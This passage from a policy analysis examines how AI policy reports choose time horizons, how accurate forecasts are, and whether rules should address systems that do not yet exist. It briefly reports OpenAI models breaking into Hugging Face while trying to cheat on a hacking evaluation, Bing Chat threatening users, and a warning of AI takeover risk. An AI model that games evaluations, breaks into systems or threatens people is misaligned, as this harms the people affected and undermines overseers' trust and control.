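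The central claim also depends on far fewer events than the full plot. AI could automate AI research even if China stole nothing, so the claim can be likely even if the full story is improbable. Likewise, a correct detail about spying would add little support for the claim.

Policy drafters can use *AI 2027* to plan an exercise. Participants could work out, for instance, which official would learn that an internal model had begun to speed up a company's research, and what that official could legally do the same week. Drafters should not cite the story as evidence that its events will happen, or base deadlines on its dates. If they want to rely on one of its claims, such as automated coding by a certain year, they should state it separately, with a probability and the evidence for it.

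## How policy reports have chosen a time horizon

Forecasts and scenarios give officials some idea of when a system might arrive, but report writers still have to decide how far ahead to look. They can set that limit by date, by capability or by how long a policy takes to work.

A date is the simplest time horizon. Readers know what "by 2030" means, and in 2030 they can check what the report got right. But AI doesn't progress at a fixed rate, so five years can bring very little change or a great deal.

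A horizon based on capability ends when AI can do some stated thing, whenever that happens. Brundage and colleagues used one for part of their 2018 report on malicious uses of AI. Their "medium term" would begin in five years or more, once attackers were using AI widely and others were defending against it, and end when neither attack nor defence needed people any more. Analysts who use such a horizon don't have to guess a year, but someone has to be able to tell when AI has reached the end point.

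The third kind of horizon is based on how long a policy takes to work. If a law needs four years to pass and take effect, its drafters have to look at least four years ahead, even if their forecasts are uncertain. An agency can issue an emergency export rule in weeks, but research funding may take much longer to produce results. In 2016, researchers told the White House that major advances in computer science had taken 15 years or more to get from the laboratory to industrial maturity. A report that recommends both measures therefore needs more than one horizon.

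### The White House in 2016

In October 2016, the Obama administration published *Preparing for the Future of Artificial Intelligence*, a report by the National Science and Technology Council, which coordinates science policy across federal agencies. The report defined general AI as a future system at least as capable as a person across the full range of mental tasks. It concluded that long-term concerns about general AI far more intelligent than people should have "little impact on current policy". The report is sometimes summarised as having set general AI aside, which is slightly broader than what it concluded.

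The council gave two reasons. First, it agreed with what it called the consensus of private-sector experts that general AI was at least decades away. The cover letter described AI that broadly matched people as "very unlikely" within 20 years (before late 2036). The second reason did not depend on when general AI might arrive. The council argued that, in the near to medium term, the government should adopt almost exactly the same policies whether or not the fears were justified. The best way to prepare for speculative risks, it said, was to deal with the security, privacy and safety problems already visible while funding longer-term research.

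The second reason is better because it would hold even if the date were wrong. It was probably sound in 2016, when there were no models for a frontier law to cover and the urgent regulatory questions were about drones and driverless cars, but it was no longer sound by October 2023. By then the federal government was requiring developers to report very large training runs, and the bills now before Congress would let officials block a model. Few people would want those powers if they expected AI to stay at its 2016 level.

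The council did suggest a way to notice such a change. It asked researchers which milestones would show that general AI might be approaching, and they gave three kinds of answer:

- One system handles a wide range of loosely defined tasks, such as a robot that does all the routine housecleaning a person can do.
- A single method works for problems that used to need several different ones.
- Researchers solve a specific technical problem, most often transfer learning, in which a model uses what it learned from one task to pick up others faster.

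As an example of transfer learning, the council described a model trained to translate English into Spanish that could then quickly learn to translate Chinese into French or write poetry in Russian. In 2023, GPT-4 could do all of these tasks with one method, though they had once needed separate programs. The housecleaning robot does not appear to exist yet. An official who followed the milestones would have had a clear warning after about seven years, but one who relied on the 20-year estimate might still see no reason to reconsider.

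That estimate has not been proved wrong, since 2036 is ten years away, but "very unlikely" already looks too confident. It also fitted poorly with a survey in the same report, in which half of the AI researchers thought human-level AI was at least 50% likely by 2040, only four years later. The council did call the survey's predictions highly uncertain. It also correctly warned that competition could make commercial laboratories more secretive and progress harder to monitor, which would hinder its own plan.

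### Fifteen years back and fifteen forward

A month before the White House report, Stanford University published the first report of its One Hundred Year Study on Artificial Intelligence, known as AI100. The project began in December 2014 and is meant to assemble a panel of experts about every five years for at least a century. Grosz and Stone, who helped shape the first report, write in *A Century Long Commitment to Assessing Artificial Intelligence and Its Impact* (2018) that the organisers had expected to spend several years preparing, but within months AI was entering daily life so quickly that they had to compress the schedule.

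The panel wrote about life in a typical North American city in 2030. It chose eight areas, including transport, healthcare, education and employment, and looked back 15 years and forward 15 in each. The organisers favoured cities because many AI technologies were likely to come together there in people's everyday lives. The panel gave little weight to views it considered too optimistic or too pessimistic, because it wanted a sober assessment from people at the centre of the field.

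A report that looks back as far as it looks forward sensibly reminds readers how much can change in 15 years, but it can also lead them to expect the same kind of change again. The panel assumed that AI systems would remain specialised, and that each application would need years of research and have to be carefully built for its purpose. As late as 2018, Grosz and Stone wrote that a general-purpose AI that could make any device more intelligent "remains science fiction". ChatGPT came out in November 2022, less than halfway from the report to 2030, and the same model could draft letters, translate them and write computer programs.

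The panel's narrower predictions have been more accurate. It expected home robots to remain limited to a few narrow jobs, and they mostly have. It projected that autonomous transport might "soon be commonplace", and driverless taxis now run in several American cities, though most cars still have drivers.

The report left out military uses because the organisers had asked the panel to write about cities. The third AI100 report, which Stanford published on November 10, 2026, had to address both omissions. *AI100 Longitudinal Study Examines How AI Has Entered the Mainstream* (Smith, 2026) lists the third report's main findings, including that military AI has gone from speculation to "a transformative force in active conflicts" and that risks once seen as pure science fiction are now emerging.

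The second panel, which reported in 2021, misjudged progress even over a shorter interval. According to Stanford HAI's *AI100* (2026), the new report revisits the 2021 predictions and examines why experts in the field underestimated how far developers could get by scaling up the transformer, the type of neural network behind today's language models. Those experts already knew the method that would produce the next five years of progress.

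AI100's best protection against such mistakes is that each panel answers the same standing questions, so later panels can publicly correct earlier ones. Its weakness is the five-year gap between reports. ChatGPT, reasoning models and AI agents all reached the public between the second report and the third, and a legislator who relied on AI100 alone would have read nothing about them until the third came out. AI100's organisers partly filled the gap by starting the AI Index, which reports every year.

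### Five years of malicious use

Brundage and colleagues chose a much shorter horizon. Their 2018 report covers technologies that were already available, at least as research demonstrations, or were plausible within the next five years, that is, by February 2023. They wanted to warn people about attacks they were "likely to see soon", and they thought confident long-term predictions were impossible.

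Four of their expectations are fairly easy to compare with what happened. One concerns spear phishing, or phishing with personalised messages.

| Expectation in 2018 | By February 2023 | By late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Criminals impersonate people with cloned voices | Rare but reported cases | Common in fraud and extortion |
| Realistic fake videos of political leaders | Crude examples | Convincing, and used to influence elections |
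| Automated spear phishing on a large scale | Models could write the messages; little evidence of large attacks | As effective as human experts in an experiment |
| Small groups attack with autonomous drones | Drone attacks, but with human pilots | AI important in war, mostly in the hands of armies |

In 2019, thieves reportedly copied a chief executive's voice and persuaded a British energy company to send them about $243,000. In March 2022, a fake video showed Ukraine's president telling soldiers to surrender, but it was so clumsy that viewers quickly spotted it. The technology for both kinds of forgery arrived within the five years, and the serious damage came later. Infobae's *Stanford midió cinco años de inteligencia artificial* (2026) reports the third AI100 panel's view that a photograph or recording is no longer reliable proof of anything.

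Automated spear phishing took longer. In 2024, Fredrik Heiding and colleagues tested it on 101 people. About 54% of recipients clicked the link in messages that an AI system had researched and written on its own, the same share as for messages by human experts, compared with 12% for generic messages. The test confirmed that the method works, but it came almost two years after the report's period ended.

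The report's expectation about drones has been the least accurate so far. Drones carrying explosives detonated near Venezuela's president in August 2018, six months after the report, but people were apparently piloting them. Nobody seems to have carried out anything like the report's scenario of a cleaning robot that recognises a minister and explodes. Hardware is harder to copy than software, and Brundage and colleagues noted that much of robotics had changed far less than image recognition.

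The report presented its scenarios as illustrations and warned that some might not be possible within five years, so a scenario that arrived late is not a failed forecast. Still, a government that prepared for all of them would have wasted little effort, though it would have been wrong to stop preparing in 2023.

The harm that followed is harder to measure. The FBI put American losses from internet crime at nearly $21 billion in 2025, up 26% from the year before. Infobae reports that the AI100 panel attributes much of the increase to AI. The increase was about $4.3 billion, so even if the panel is right, AI explains only a fraction of the total. Bengio and colleagues found that AI-assisted fraud and blackmail are well documented, but that systematic data on how common and severe they are is still limited. Some forecasts cannot be scored at all. In a survey of people at the Black Hat security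 conference, cited in the 2018 report, 62% expected attackers to use AI within 12 months. It is unclear whether they were right, because the traces of a successful attack often don't show whether a person or a program carried it out.

The 2018 report's exclusions caused more trouble than its five-year limit. Brundage and colleagues considered only cases in which someone uses or hijacks an AI system to cause harm. In the Hugging Face breach of July 2026, according to Infobae, OpenAI's models broke in without being told to, while trying to cheat on an evaluation of their hacking skills. The report anticipated automated hacking, but its definition of misuse would leave out this case because no person intended the attack.

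It also set aside mass unemployment and a "race to the bottom" in which competing developers neglect safety. Mass unemployment has not happened, though the evidence on jobs is mixed. Infobae cites a Stanford estimate that by June 2026, employment among workers aged 22 to 25 in the occupations most exposed to AI was 19% lower than if it had kept pace with employment among their peers in less exposed work. An Anthropic study found slower hiring of young people but no higher unemployment in such occupations, and research in Denmark found no effect on earnings or hours. Competition between developers is now a central problem, as shown by the argument over whether American companies can slow down without losing their lead to China.

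The 2018 group called the threats it excluded "real, important, and urgent" and left them to others, which is a reasonable way to keep a report manageable. But a legislator who bases a bill's scope on a single report also adopts its exclusions. The five-year rule covered mostly the right technologies, and a ten-year rule would still have left out the Hugging Face breach.

### The frontier, with a view to 2030

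The *International AI Safety Report* defines its scope by capability and its time horizon by date. Its first full edition, in January 2025, also covered bias, privacy, copyright and AI's effects on the environment. Bengio and colleagues dropped those subjects from the second edition and covered only "emerging risks", meaning those at the frontier. They reasoned that careful analysis is most valuable where uncertainty is greatest, and that a new United Nations scientific panel would cover broader concerns.

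The boundary is looser than that definition suggests, because the 2026 edition has a chapter on scams, blackmail and fake intimate images, all of which are possible with models well behind the best. Including this chapter is probably a good thing, since a report that strictly followed the frontier would have had to ignore fake intimate images once the technology became ordinary. According to Infobae, those made without consent increased by 1,600% between 2023 and 2025.

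For the period to 2030, Bengio and colleagues drew on the OECD's scenarios of slower, steady and faster progress. They said progress could accelerate if, for example, AI began to speed up AI research. METR found evidence of this at Anthropic within the year. The horizon was long enough to include the event, but a reader who planned to deal with it towards 2030 would have been unprepared, because the end date of a period doesn't indicate when events within it will happen.

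The writers had already decided that one report a year was too slow, and in the autumn of 2025 they published two shorter updates. Yoshua Bengio and the two lead writers explained that AI was advancing faster than an annual report could track. Updates make the evidence more recent without extending the horizon, and for a subject like this, that may be more useful than looking a few years further ahead. A forecast to 2030 that starts from measurements of last month's models has to predict less change than one that starts from models a year old.

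### How accuracy falls with distance

The best-known evidence on long-range forecasts comes from the psychologist Philip Tetlock. From the mid-1980s to 2003, he collected roughly 28,000 predictions from 284 people who commented on politics and economics for a living. Many questions offered three outcomes, such as a country's growth rising, falling or staying about the same. As a group, the experts did only slightly better than chance. In *Superforecasting* (2015), written with Dan Gardner, Tetlock reports that the experts' accuracy declined towards chance about five years out.

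Skill can extend that range somewhat. Between 2011 and 2015, Tetlock's team competed in a forecasting tournament run by a US intelligence research agency. Thousands of volunteers answered questions that mostly resolved within a year. The top performers, the original superforecasters, were more accurate 300 days before an event than the other volunteers were 100 days before it. This is a threefold gain in range, but from a starting point of only a few months.

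Forecast accuracy also depends on the subject. In 2023, Tetlock and three colleagues scored forecasts that people had made in 1988 and 1997 about events 5, 10 and 25 years ahead. They chose two subjects that change slowly, the spread of nuclear weapons to new countries and changes to national borders. Specialists beat generalists on nuclear weapons but not on borders, and accuracy fell faster on the topics where expertise gave no advantage. AI changes quickly, so its forecasters should probably expect a steeper decline.

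Technology forecasts have a similar record. The National Science and Technology Council cites a large review of 50 years of them, which found that those looking more than ten years ahead were rarely more accurate than a coin flip. It also cites a review of 95 predictions about general AI made between 1950 and 2012, most of which put its arrival within the next 20 years, no matter when they were made. Twenty years seems to suit forecasters because it is near enough to interest readers but too far away for anyone to hold them to it. The council itself thought general AI was unlikely to arrive within 20 years.

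Being right half the time can be impressive, though, because most specific predictions about technology are unlikely to come true. The State of AI Report, an annual industry review, makes this point about its own record. Each edition predicts unusual events for the next 12 months, such as a particular acquisition falling through. Of the 69 predictions it has graded since 2018, 33 (48%) came true, 13 partly did and 23 failed, even though they looked only one year ahead.

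Forecasters do better over a year when they only have to estimate a score. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* compares the median forecasts for several benchmarks with the results. The medians were almost exactly right on FrontierMath and on RE-Bench, a test of AI research tasks, and fairly close on two others. But the median for Cybench, a cybersecurity test, was 20 percentage points too low. Some respondents had ignored the existing trend because they expected the test to be hard, and others thought companies would be reluctant to publish high hacking scores. An official who relied on these forecasts would therefore have underestimated AI's hacking ability, which is more dangerous than its mathematical ability.

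Forecasters have mostly underestimated recent AI progress. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared several groups' forecasts with what happened over the previous 18 months. Superforecasters and the general public had underestimated progress the most, and AI experts somewhat less. Company leaders were slightly too optimistic, as developments they had expected within six months typically took 6 to 18 months.

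Turning this into a rule for the next decade would be rash, because forecasts of fast progress will look good after eighteen months of unusually fast progress. In 1957 the AI pioneer Herbert Simon predicted that a computer would outplay people at chess within ten years, and it took 40. Adjusting today's forecasts to correct for the errors of 2025 and 2026 could make them as wrong as Simon's.

These studies suggest that a drafter can rely on numerical forecasts for about a year ahead, should treat five-year forecasts as rough, and should not make a law depend on any particular forecast beyond ten years. The studies cannot be combined into a single curve for AI, because people ask different questions at different time horizons.

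### Expert dates in 2026

Experts' forecasts for the more distant future now differ by decades. In November 2026 Paul Christiano, the safety researcher who wrote about "prosaic" AI, told an audience in Toronto that there was "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next three years", which means by late 2029. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* presents responses from the eighth wave of the institute's expert panel, collected in April and May. The institute asked when AI would outperform 90th-percentile professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation. Assuming this happens this century, the median expert's answer was 2050 and the median superforecaster's was 2047.

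The two dates are about 20 years apart, but they refer to different events. The panel's milestone requires success in every such occupation, so its date depends on the hardest one. AI could be better than nearly all programmers, lawyers and accountants in 2032 and still miss the milestone because it had not yet succeeded at, say, diplomacy. A takeover would need only the abilities that matter for gaining control, such as hacking, persuasion and planning. A person could therefore consistently believe both Christiano's warning and the panel's median.

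The figures also differ in what they measure. Christiano spoke of a high risk, which need not mean a takeover is more likely than not. The panel gave a median, so half of its answers were earlier. Its date also assumes the milestone is reached by 2100, so anyone who thinks it may never be reached would give a later unconditional date. The panel answered before METR's study of Anthropic and most of 2026's advances in mathematics, which could well have led some members to give earlier dates.

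The forecasts that followed *AI 2027* put automated AI research at around 2030 and 2032, between these dates. A report that quotes any of these dates should name the event as well as the year. A newspaper reader who saw both "experts expect AGI around 2050" and "experts warn of disaster by 2029" would reasonably conclude that experts are unreliable, when they were answering different questions.

Even when forecasts are separated by the event they predict, they vary too widely for a legislator to base a time horizon on them. A legislator would do better to start with how long the legislation itself will take.

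### The lead-time argument

Suppose legislators start work on a law in December 2026. They base it on today's models because those are the only ones anyone can test. The law takes two years to pass and another 18 months to start, the delay in most of the SAFE AI Act. It first applies in mid-2030, three and a half years after the evidence behind it. If the compute in the largest training runs keeps growing fivefold a year, it will by then have grown by a factor of

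5^3.5 ≈ 280

On this argument, a drafter who refuses to look ahead because the future is speculative still makes an assumption about it, since the law will govern the models of 2030 as though they were those of 2026. The law would also take effect several months after the period covered by Christiano's warning ends.

The factor of 280 depends on the assumed trend. The *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI (Interim Report)* (2024) projected that by the end of 2026 some models would use 40 to 100 times as much compute as the largest of 2023. That is growth of 3.4 to 4.6 times a year over three years, which would give a factor of 74 to 215 over three and a half years. The report also projected that training methods would become 3 to 20 times as efficient. Combining the two gives 120 to 2,000 times as much effective compute, a very wide range for a forecast of less than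 three years.

The argument does not depend on an exact figure, or even on growth in compute. Most of Anthropic's 2026 models used less compute than the American threshold but still improved quickly. On Epoch AI's index, three and a half years at the recent rate of 14 points a year would add 49 points, about two and a half times the gap between Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5. Even at half that rate, the index would rise by more than 24 points before the law took effect.

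Actual lead times vary widely. California's legislature received SB 53 in January 2025, and the law took effect a year later. If the largest training runs grew fivefold a year, they would have grown only fivefold in that time. But SB 53 followed the failure of SB 1047, which dates from February 2024, so the whole effort took nearly two years. The European Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021, and its rules for general-purpose models began to apply in August 2025, more than four years later. At the same growth rate, the largest training runs would have grown about 1,000-fold over that period.

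The obvious reply is that legislators can write rules for present models and amend them as evidence comes in, so they do not have to predict in 2026 what models will be like in 2030. Forecasts lose accuracy quickly, so this may be wiser than legislating on a guess. The drafting of the AI Act gives this reply some support. The Commission's 2021 proposal contained no rules specifically for general-purpose models. The European Parliament and the member states added them after ChatGPT appeared, while they were still working on the text. OpenAI had trained GPT-3, the best-known language model at the time of the proposal, with about 3 × 10^23 FLOP. The training-compute threshold in the final law was more than 30 times higher.

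The Europeans were partly lucky, however, because ChatGPT arrived about a year before the negotiators reached agreement, while the bill could still be revised. If it had arrived a year after the agreement, adding the new rules would have taken much longer and required another proposal, another round of negotiation and another transition period.

Revision shortens the distance a drafter has to see but cannot reduce it to zero. A rule has to work from the day it starts until the day the next version replaces it. The drafter's minimum horizon is therefore the lead time plus the interval between revisions:

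H = L + R

If the first law takes three and a half years and the first revision takes effect two years after that, H is five and a half years. H is three years for later amendments that take one year to make and last for two. If the largest run grows fivefold a year, it grows 125-fold in those three years. Regular revision is much better than leaving a law unchanged for a decade, but drafters still have to make some judgements about systems that don't exist yet.

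The reply also assumes that correcting a mistake can wait until the next revision. That is often true of a reporting duty that covers too few companies, since the legislature can extend it a year later with little harm done. But if a developer releases the weights of a dangerous model in the meantime, no amendment can recall the copies. For harms of that kind, the useful horizon is the time until the harm becomes possible, and the legislature has to finish its work before then.

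Governments also need evidence to recognize when a law needs revising, and outsiders often lack evidence about models that companies use internally. A first law that requires companies to report such models makes later revisions better informed, even if its other provisions soon become outdated. Without this requirement, the law may stay unchanged because nobody in government knows what has happened.

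Legislators who distrust long forecasts therefore have good reason to shorten the process of changing rules. If a government could amend its rules in six months and did so every year, it would need to forecast only 18 months ahead. Forecasters have been reasonably accurate over about that period, at least for benchmark scores, although their predictions have tended to be too low.

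## Whether to make rules for systems that do not yet exist

Even a government that can amend its rules in six months has to write them for models that are more than a year away. Some legislators and researchers object to doing this at all. In their view, a law should wait until there is evidence of the harm it is meant to prevent. The bare argument is short:

1. Policy should rest on evidence.
2. There is no evidence about systems that do not exist.
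3. Policy should therefore address existing systems only.

Hardly anyone defends this position in exactly this form, but versions of it have influenced real decisions. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) collects several. When Governor Newsom vetoed California's SB 1047, he called for an approach based on "empirical evidence and science". Representative Zoe Lofgren and other members of Congress had told him there was little scientific evidence that advanced models cause mass casualties. The investor Martin Casado wanted governments to keep to existing rules until they understood AI's marginal risk, meaning the risk it adds to that of other computer systems. A 2024 article by Rishi Bommasani and 16 co-authors made the narrower claim that risks should meet a high standard of evidence before policymakers adopt "highly committal" policy, which leaves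 room for lighter measures on weaker evidence.

Rules based on a wrong guess about future AI can do harm, which is a serious reason for restraint. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor predict that AI will transform society over decades, much as electricity did. If so, they argue, drastic measures against an uncontrollable superintelligence would make matters much worse, because the real problems would be familiar ones such as inequality. For example, a rule that restricted advanced AI to a few licensed companies could add to that inequality.

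The argument works only if "evidence" means the same thing in both premises. If it means only harm that people have already observed, there is none about future systems, but few people think all policy must wait for observed harm. If it also includes test results, trends and known mechanisms, the demand for evidence is reasonable, but there is often some evidence about systems that do not exist yet.

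### What counts as evidence

Standards of evidence differ between fields. Health officials generally rely on randomised trials or observational data, while economic officials also use forecasts based on theory. For example, a central bank raises interest rates in response to inflation that has not happened yet.

In the month of the veto, Newsom asked three research leaders for a report on how California should govern AI. In the resulting *California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, Bommasani, Singer and colleagues (2025) take the broader view of evidence. They accept modelling, simulations, comparisons with historical cases, and adversarial testing, in which testers try to make a system misbehave. They point out that nobody needs to watch a nuclear weapon explode to predict reliably that it would do extensive damage.

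Anthropic and OpenAI have both extrapolated from tests of existing models to predict the risks of models they had not yet released. In February 2025, Anthropic reported a "substantial probability" that its next model would need stronger safeguards against people seeking to make weapons. In May, it released Claude Opus 4 with additional safeguards because it could not rule out that the model needed them. OpenAI reported in April that its models were "on the cusp" of meaningfully helping novices create known biological threats, and that it expected them to reach that point soon.

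This evidence has limits. The companies ran the tests themselves, and failing to rule out a danger does not show that it exists. The results also apply only a few months ahead. Narayanan and Kapoor object to estimates of the probability of catastrophe from artificial general intelligence because there are no past data to calibrate them, and a test of this year's model does little to answer that objection. The objection is strong against a precise probability for 2040 but much weaker against a claim about the next release.

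The existing evidence is also incomplete in ways that favour some conclusions over others. Casper and his co-authors give the example of Microsoft's Bing Chat, which sometimes threatened its users in early 2023. Microsoft fixed the problem but never published a report on the cause. Effects on society are also harder to study in a laboratory than a model's test scores, and much of the research comes from companies that regulation would affect.

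A record without accidents can also mislead. The space shuttle Challenger flew successfully nine times before it broke apart in 1986. Even if the chance of disaster on each flight had been 28%, there would have been a 5% chance of nine safe flights in a row (0.72^9 ≈ 0.05). A few years without an AI catastrophe are similarly weak evidence of how safe a much more capable model would be.

Casper and colleagues compare calls for more evidence with the tobacco and fossil fuel industries' campaigns to delay regulation. They also criticise the 2024 article for not disclosing the industry ties of five of its 17 authors. That criticism is fair, but it does not show that the article was wrong. The historical comparison is imperfect because those industries disputed or hid existing evidence of harm, whereas evidence about future AI can be thin even when nobody hides anything. Bommasani and colleagues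 use the same two industries as case studies but do not assume that AI companies have the same motives. They conclude from these cases that governments need independent checks on what companies say about risk.

### The evidence dilemma

The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio et al.) describes the choice between acting early and waiting as a dilemma, since AI systems improve rapidly while evidence of their risks emerges slowly and is hard to assess. A government that acts too early may entrench measures that don't work, and one that waits for conclusive data may leave society exposed to serious harm.

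The January 2025 edition, as quoted by Bommasani and colleagues, described the dilemma slightly differently. Early measures might prove "ineffective or unnecessary", but waiting might make it impossible to reduce a risk if capabilities suddenly leapt ahead. The 2026 edition adds that a bad rule may be hard to remove. Neither edition recommends a particular policy, so the dilemma does not by itself favour action or delay.

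Waiting to make rules is a choice with its own drawbacks. It is sensible if the evidence will arrive anyway, early enough to act on, and if people can repair any harm done in the meantime. For example, a government could reasonably wait to see whether AI tutors help children learn, because it could change course later.

Biological weapons meet none of these conditions. Anthropic (2026) reports that its models now pass most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so the company can no longer argue strongly that the risk is low, but the tests do not show that the risk is high either. The company supported an extensive laboratory trial, and the results were still ambiguous. Such studies also take so long that more powerful models are available by the time they finish. A legislature that insisted on a completed study before acting would, by the same standard, then have to wait for a study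 of the newer models, and passing a law would take additional time.

A decision not to make rules can also be hard to reverse. Bommasani and colleagues use the early internet to show that initial technical decisions can persist long after their risks become clear. Supporters of regulatory restraint could respond that the internet also grew quickly under light regulation. Either way, a government that does nothing in the first years still influences how the technology develops.

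### Rules that produce evidence

Casper and colleagues suggest easing the dilemma by distinguishing between two kinds of regulation. Substantive regulation limits what developers may do with their systems, and process regulation limits how they do it. In the food industry, a ban on an ingredient is substantive regulation, while a requirement to print nutrition facts is process regulation. They accept that a lack of scientific understanding can be a good reason to postpone substantive rules, but consider it a reason to adopt process rules sooner, because process rules produce the missing information.

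They list 15 such measures. Some would require developers to register their most advanced systems, including those used only internally, assess the risks and let outsiders do the same, and report serious incidents. Others would protect whistleblowers and set up government institutes to evaluate models. By their count, as of February 2025 the European Union had fully adopted nine of the 15, and the United States only one, its AI safety institute.

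Documentation requirements also change what companies write down. Casper and colleagues quote legal advice warning businesses that an opposing lawyer could use internal documents, such as an engineer's email about a design flaw, in court. A company that follows this advice will record fewer dangers than its engineers know about. If the law requires a risk assessment, the company can no longer avoid liability by not writing the risks down.

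One objection to these measures is that they burden developers. Casper and colleagues reply that the leading companies have already publicly committed to the most demanding ones. This is convincing for large companies but less so for smaller ones, which is a reason to apply the duties only above a compute or revenue threshold. Casper and colleagues go too far in calling the risk of unnecessary paperwork "practically negligible", since a regulator with few experts could easily spend its time reading reports on harmless models.

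Another objection is that reporting rules will lead to stricter ones. Casper and colleagues answer that this would happen only if the information persuaded policymakers, which is how evidence-based policy is supposed to work. They are right, though a badly designed report could also mislead policymakers.

The two sides agree on more than their papers' titles suggest. The California working group recommends greater transparency, outside evaluation, whistleblower protection and incident reporting, all of which are on Casper's list. California enacted SB 53 about three months after the group's report. That law also mostly regulates process. It requires large developers to publish how they manage catastrophic risks and does not ban any kind of model. The remaining disagreement is mainly about substantive rules, such as rules that would stop a developer from training or releasing a system.

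### Whether early rules can be undone

The case for restraint is stronger if a mistaken rule is likely to last. American experience with compute thresholds is mixed on this point. Executive Order 14110 lasted less than 15 months, but its threshold of 10^26 operations survives in state laws and the FRONTIER Act. Officials chose that threshold as a stopgap in 2023, and it may still determine which developers the law covers in 2028.

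Drafters can make rules easier to correct. In *From Principles to Rules*, Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues (2024) advise regulators to start with broad principles, such as a duty to make frontier systems safe and secure, and to supervise closely how companies comply. Regulators would then add specific rules as they learned which practices worked. Principles go out of date more slowly than specific rules, but they leave developers less certain of their duties and cost more to enforce. The approach therefore depends on regulators acquiring expertise quickly, which Schuett and colleagues call urgent.

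Arnold and Bernardo (2025), in *Draft Report of the Joint California Policy Working Group*, suggest more specific protections. A law can set regular review dates and exempt a model that has caused no problem after months of use. It can also include a purpose clause that limits how far an agency may extend the law, for instance only to the most advanced models or those that substantially increase a named risk. With these provisions, officials could correct many mistakes without a new statute.

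A rule can do permanent harm even if it is later repealed. If a ban delays a drug by two years, repealing the ban does not bring back the patients who might have lived. Going without a rule can also do permanent harm, because nobody can recall the weights of a dangerous model after people have downloaded them, and a pandemic cannot be undone. Neither caution about AI nor caution about regulation is automatically the safer choice.

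The argument for restraint holds up only as a sliding scale, on which a rule needs stronger evidence the more burdensome it is and the harder it is to undo. A plausible risk is enough to justify a requirement to report large training runs. The permanent ban on superintelligence that Senator Sanders and Representative Casar have proposed needs at least a well-supported account of why such a system could not be made safe. A power to block dangerous models lies between these two, because Congress would create it before the models existed, but an official would use it only after examining a particular model.

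### Resilience instead of prediction

Legislators can also prepare for future systems without regulating them. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) recommend this in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, which announces a new research organisation. They expect capabilities to keep improving quickly and call advanced AI transformative, but they think how fast it transforms society will depend mostly on how fast people and organisations change. They criticise both people who expect superintelligence to overcome every obstacle and people who treat existing professions and institutions as fixed.

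Kapoor and colleagues use medicine as their main example. AI may speed up drug discovery, but clinical trials would still take years. They ask whether regulators could test drugs faster and what prevents more testing by computer simulation.

Kapoor and colleagues favour a range of defences against AI risks and describe resilience as the most neglected. Resilience means that society can withstand an attack or accident even if the AI itself is dangerous. Better software security, for instance, protects a hospital against human hackers as well as AI. Much of the spending on resilience is therefore worthwhile even if the feared system never appears, which is a major advantage when forecasts are uncertain. They also expect highly capable models to remain widely available, so they do not think that aligning the models or restricting who has them is enough.

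The best objection follows from their own view of institutions. If organisations change slowly, they will also build defences slowly. A hospital may need years to replace its old software, but a criminal with a new model can attack it without anyone's approval. The bottlenecks that delay AI's benefits may therefore delay protection more than they delay harm. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) also warns that if AI greatly accelerates AI research, other threats, including biological ones, could develop very quickly.

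Kapoor and colleagues have a partial answer, because they doubt that such acceleration is close. They see a "growing chasm" between AI's results on tasks that are easy to check and its results on open-ended ones. In their first test of whether AI agents could do open-ended AI research, expert reviewers clearly rejected the agents' papers. They plan to repeat the test regularly to give early warning. But METR found that AI was already speeding up research at Anthropic under human direction, and that kind of speedup does not require agents to write good papers alone.

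The objection is a good reason to start building resilience early and to restrict the most dangerous capabilities in the meantime. It does not show that resilience is a mistake, since restrictions on developers will probably fail at some point and society will then need defences. Resilience also requires some foresight. An official who strengthens the monitoring of DNA orders because a future model might help someone design a pathogen is making policy for a system that does not yet exist.

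### Whether distant risks distract from present ones

Another argument for restraint is that talk of future catastrophe diverts attention from harm AI is already doing. In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute published an open letter calling for a pause of at least six months in training systems more powerful than GPT-4. *Future Shock* recounts the reply that Timnit Gebru, Emily Bender, Angelina McMillan-Major and Margaret Mitchell published two days later. They argued that the letter ignored the exploitation of workers, the spread of synthetic media and the concentration of power among a few people. *Big bang, low bar* disputes a later *Nature* editorial that urged people to stop talking about "tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today".

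This is partly a factual claim, and Hoes and Gilardi (2025) tested it in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, using three online experiments with 10,800 participants in total. The first, in February 2024, had 3,000 American participants. The second, in May, had 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons, and the third, in June, had 4,800 Americans. Nobody took part in more than one experiment.

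Hoes and Gilardi divided the participants into four groups. Three groups each read five headlines with short introductions, one group about AI's existential risks, one about its immediate harms and one about its benefits. The control group read none. ChatGPT had rewritten real headlines in the style of the *New York Times* so that they would differ in topic but not in style. Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes, how likely these were within ten years, and how great their impact would be.

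The table shows how the headlines about existential risk changed people's ratings. An adjusted p-value is the probability of a difference at least as large as the one observed if the headlines had no effect, corrected for the number of hypotheses tested. Researchers usually treat values below 0.05 as significant.

| What participants rated | Experiment | Scale | Effect | Adjusted p |
|---|---|---|---|---|
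| AI's capability to cause existential harm | First | 1–5 | +0.28 | Below 0.01 |
| | Third | 1–5 | +0.25 | 0.01 |
| | Third | 1–10 | +0.31 | 0.25 |
| AI's capability to cause immediate harm | First | 1–5 | +0.18 | Below 0.01 |
| | Third | 1–5 | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| | Third | 1–10 | +0.14 | 0.56 |
| Likelihood of immediate harm | Second | 1–10 | +0.36 | 0.37 |
| | Third | 1–10 | +0.07 | 0.71 |
| Impact of immediate harm | Second | 1–10 | −0.42 | 0.051 |
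| | Third | 1–10 | +0.11 | 0.67 |

The experiments gave little evidence that the headlines distracted people from immediate harms, since only one rating of those harms fell. In the second experiment, people who read about existential risk rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower on the ten-point scale, but the result just missed significance and the larger third experiment did not reproduce it. In every group, participants also considered AI more capable of causing immediate harm than existential harm, and more likely to do so.

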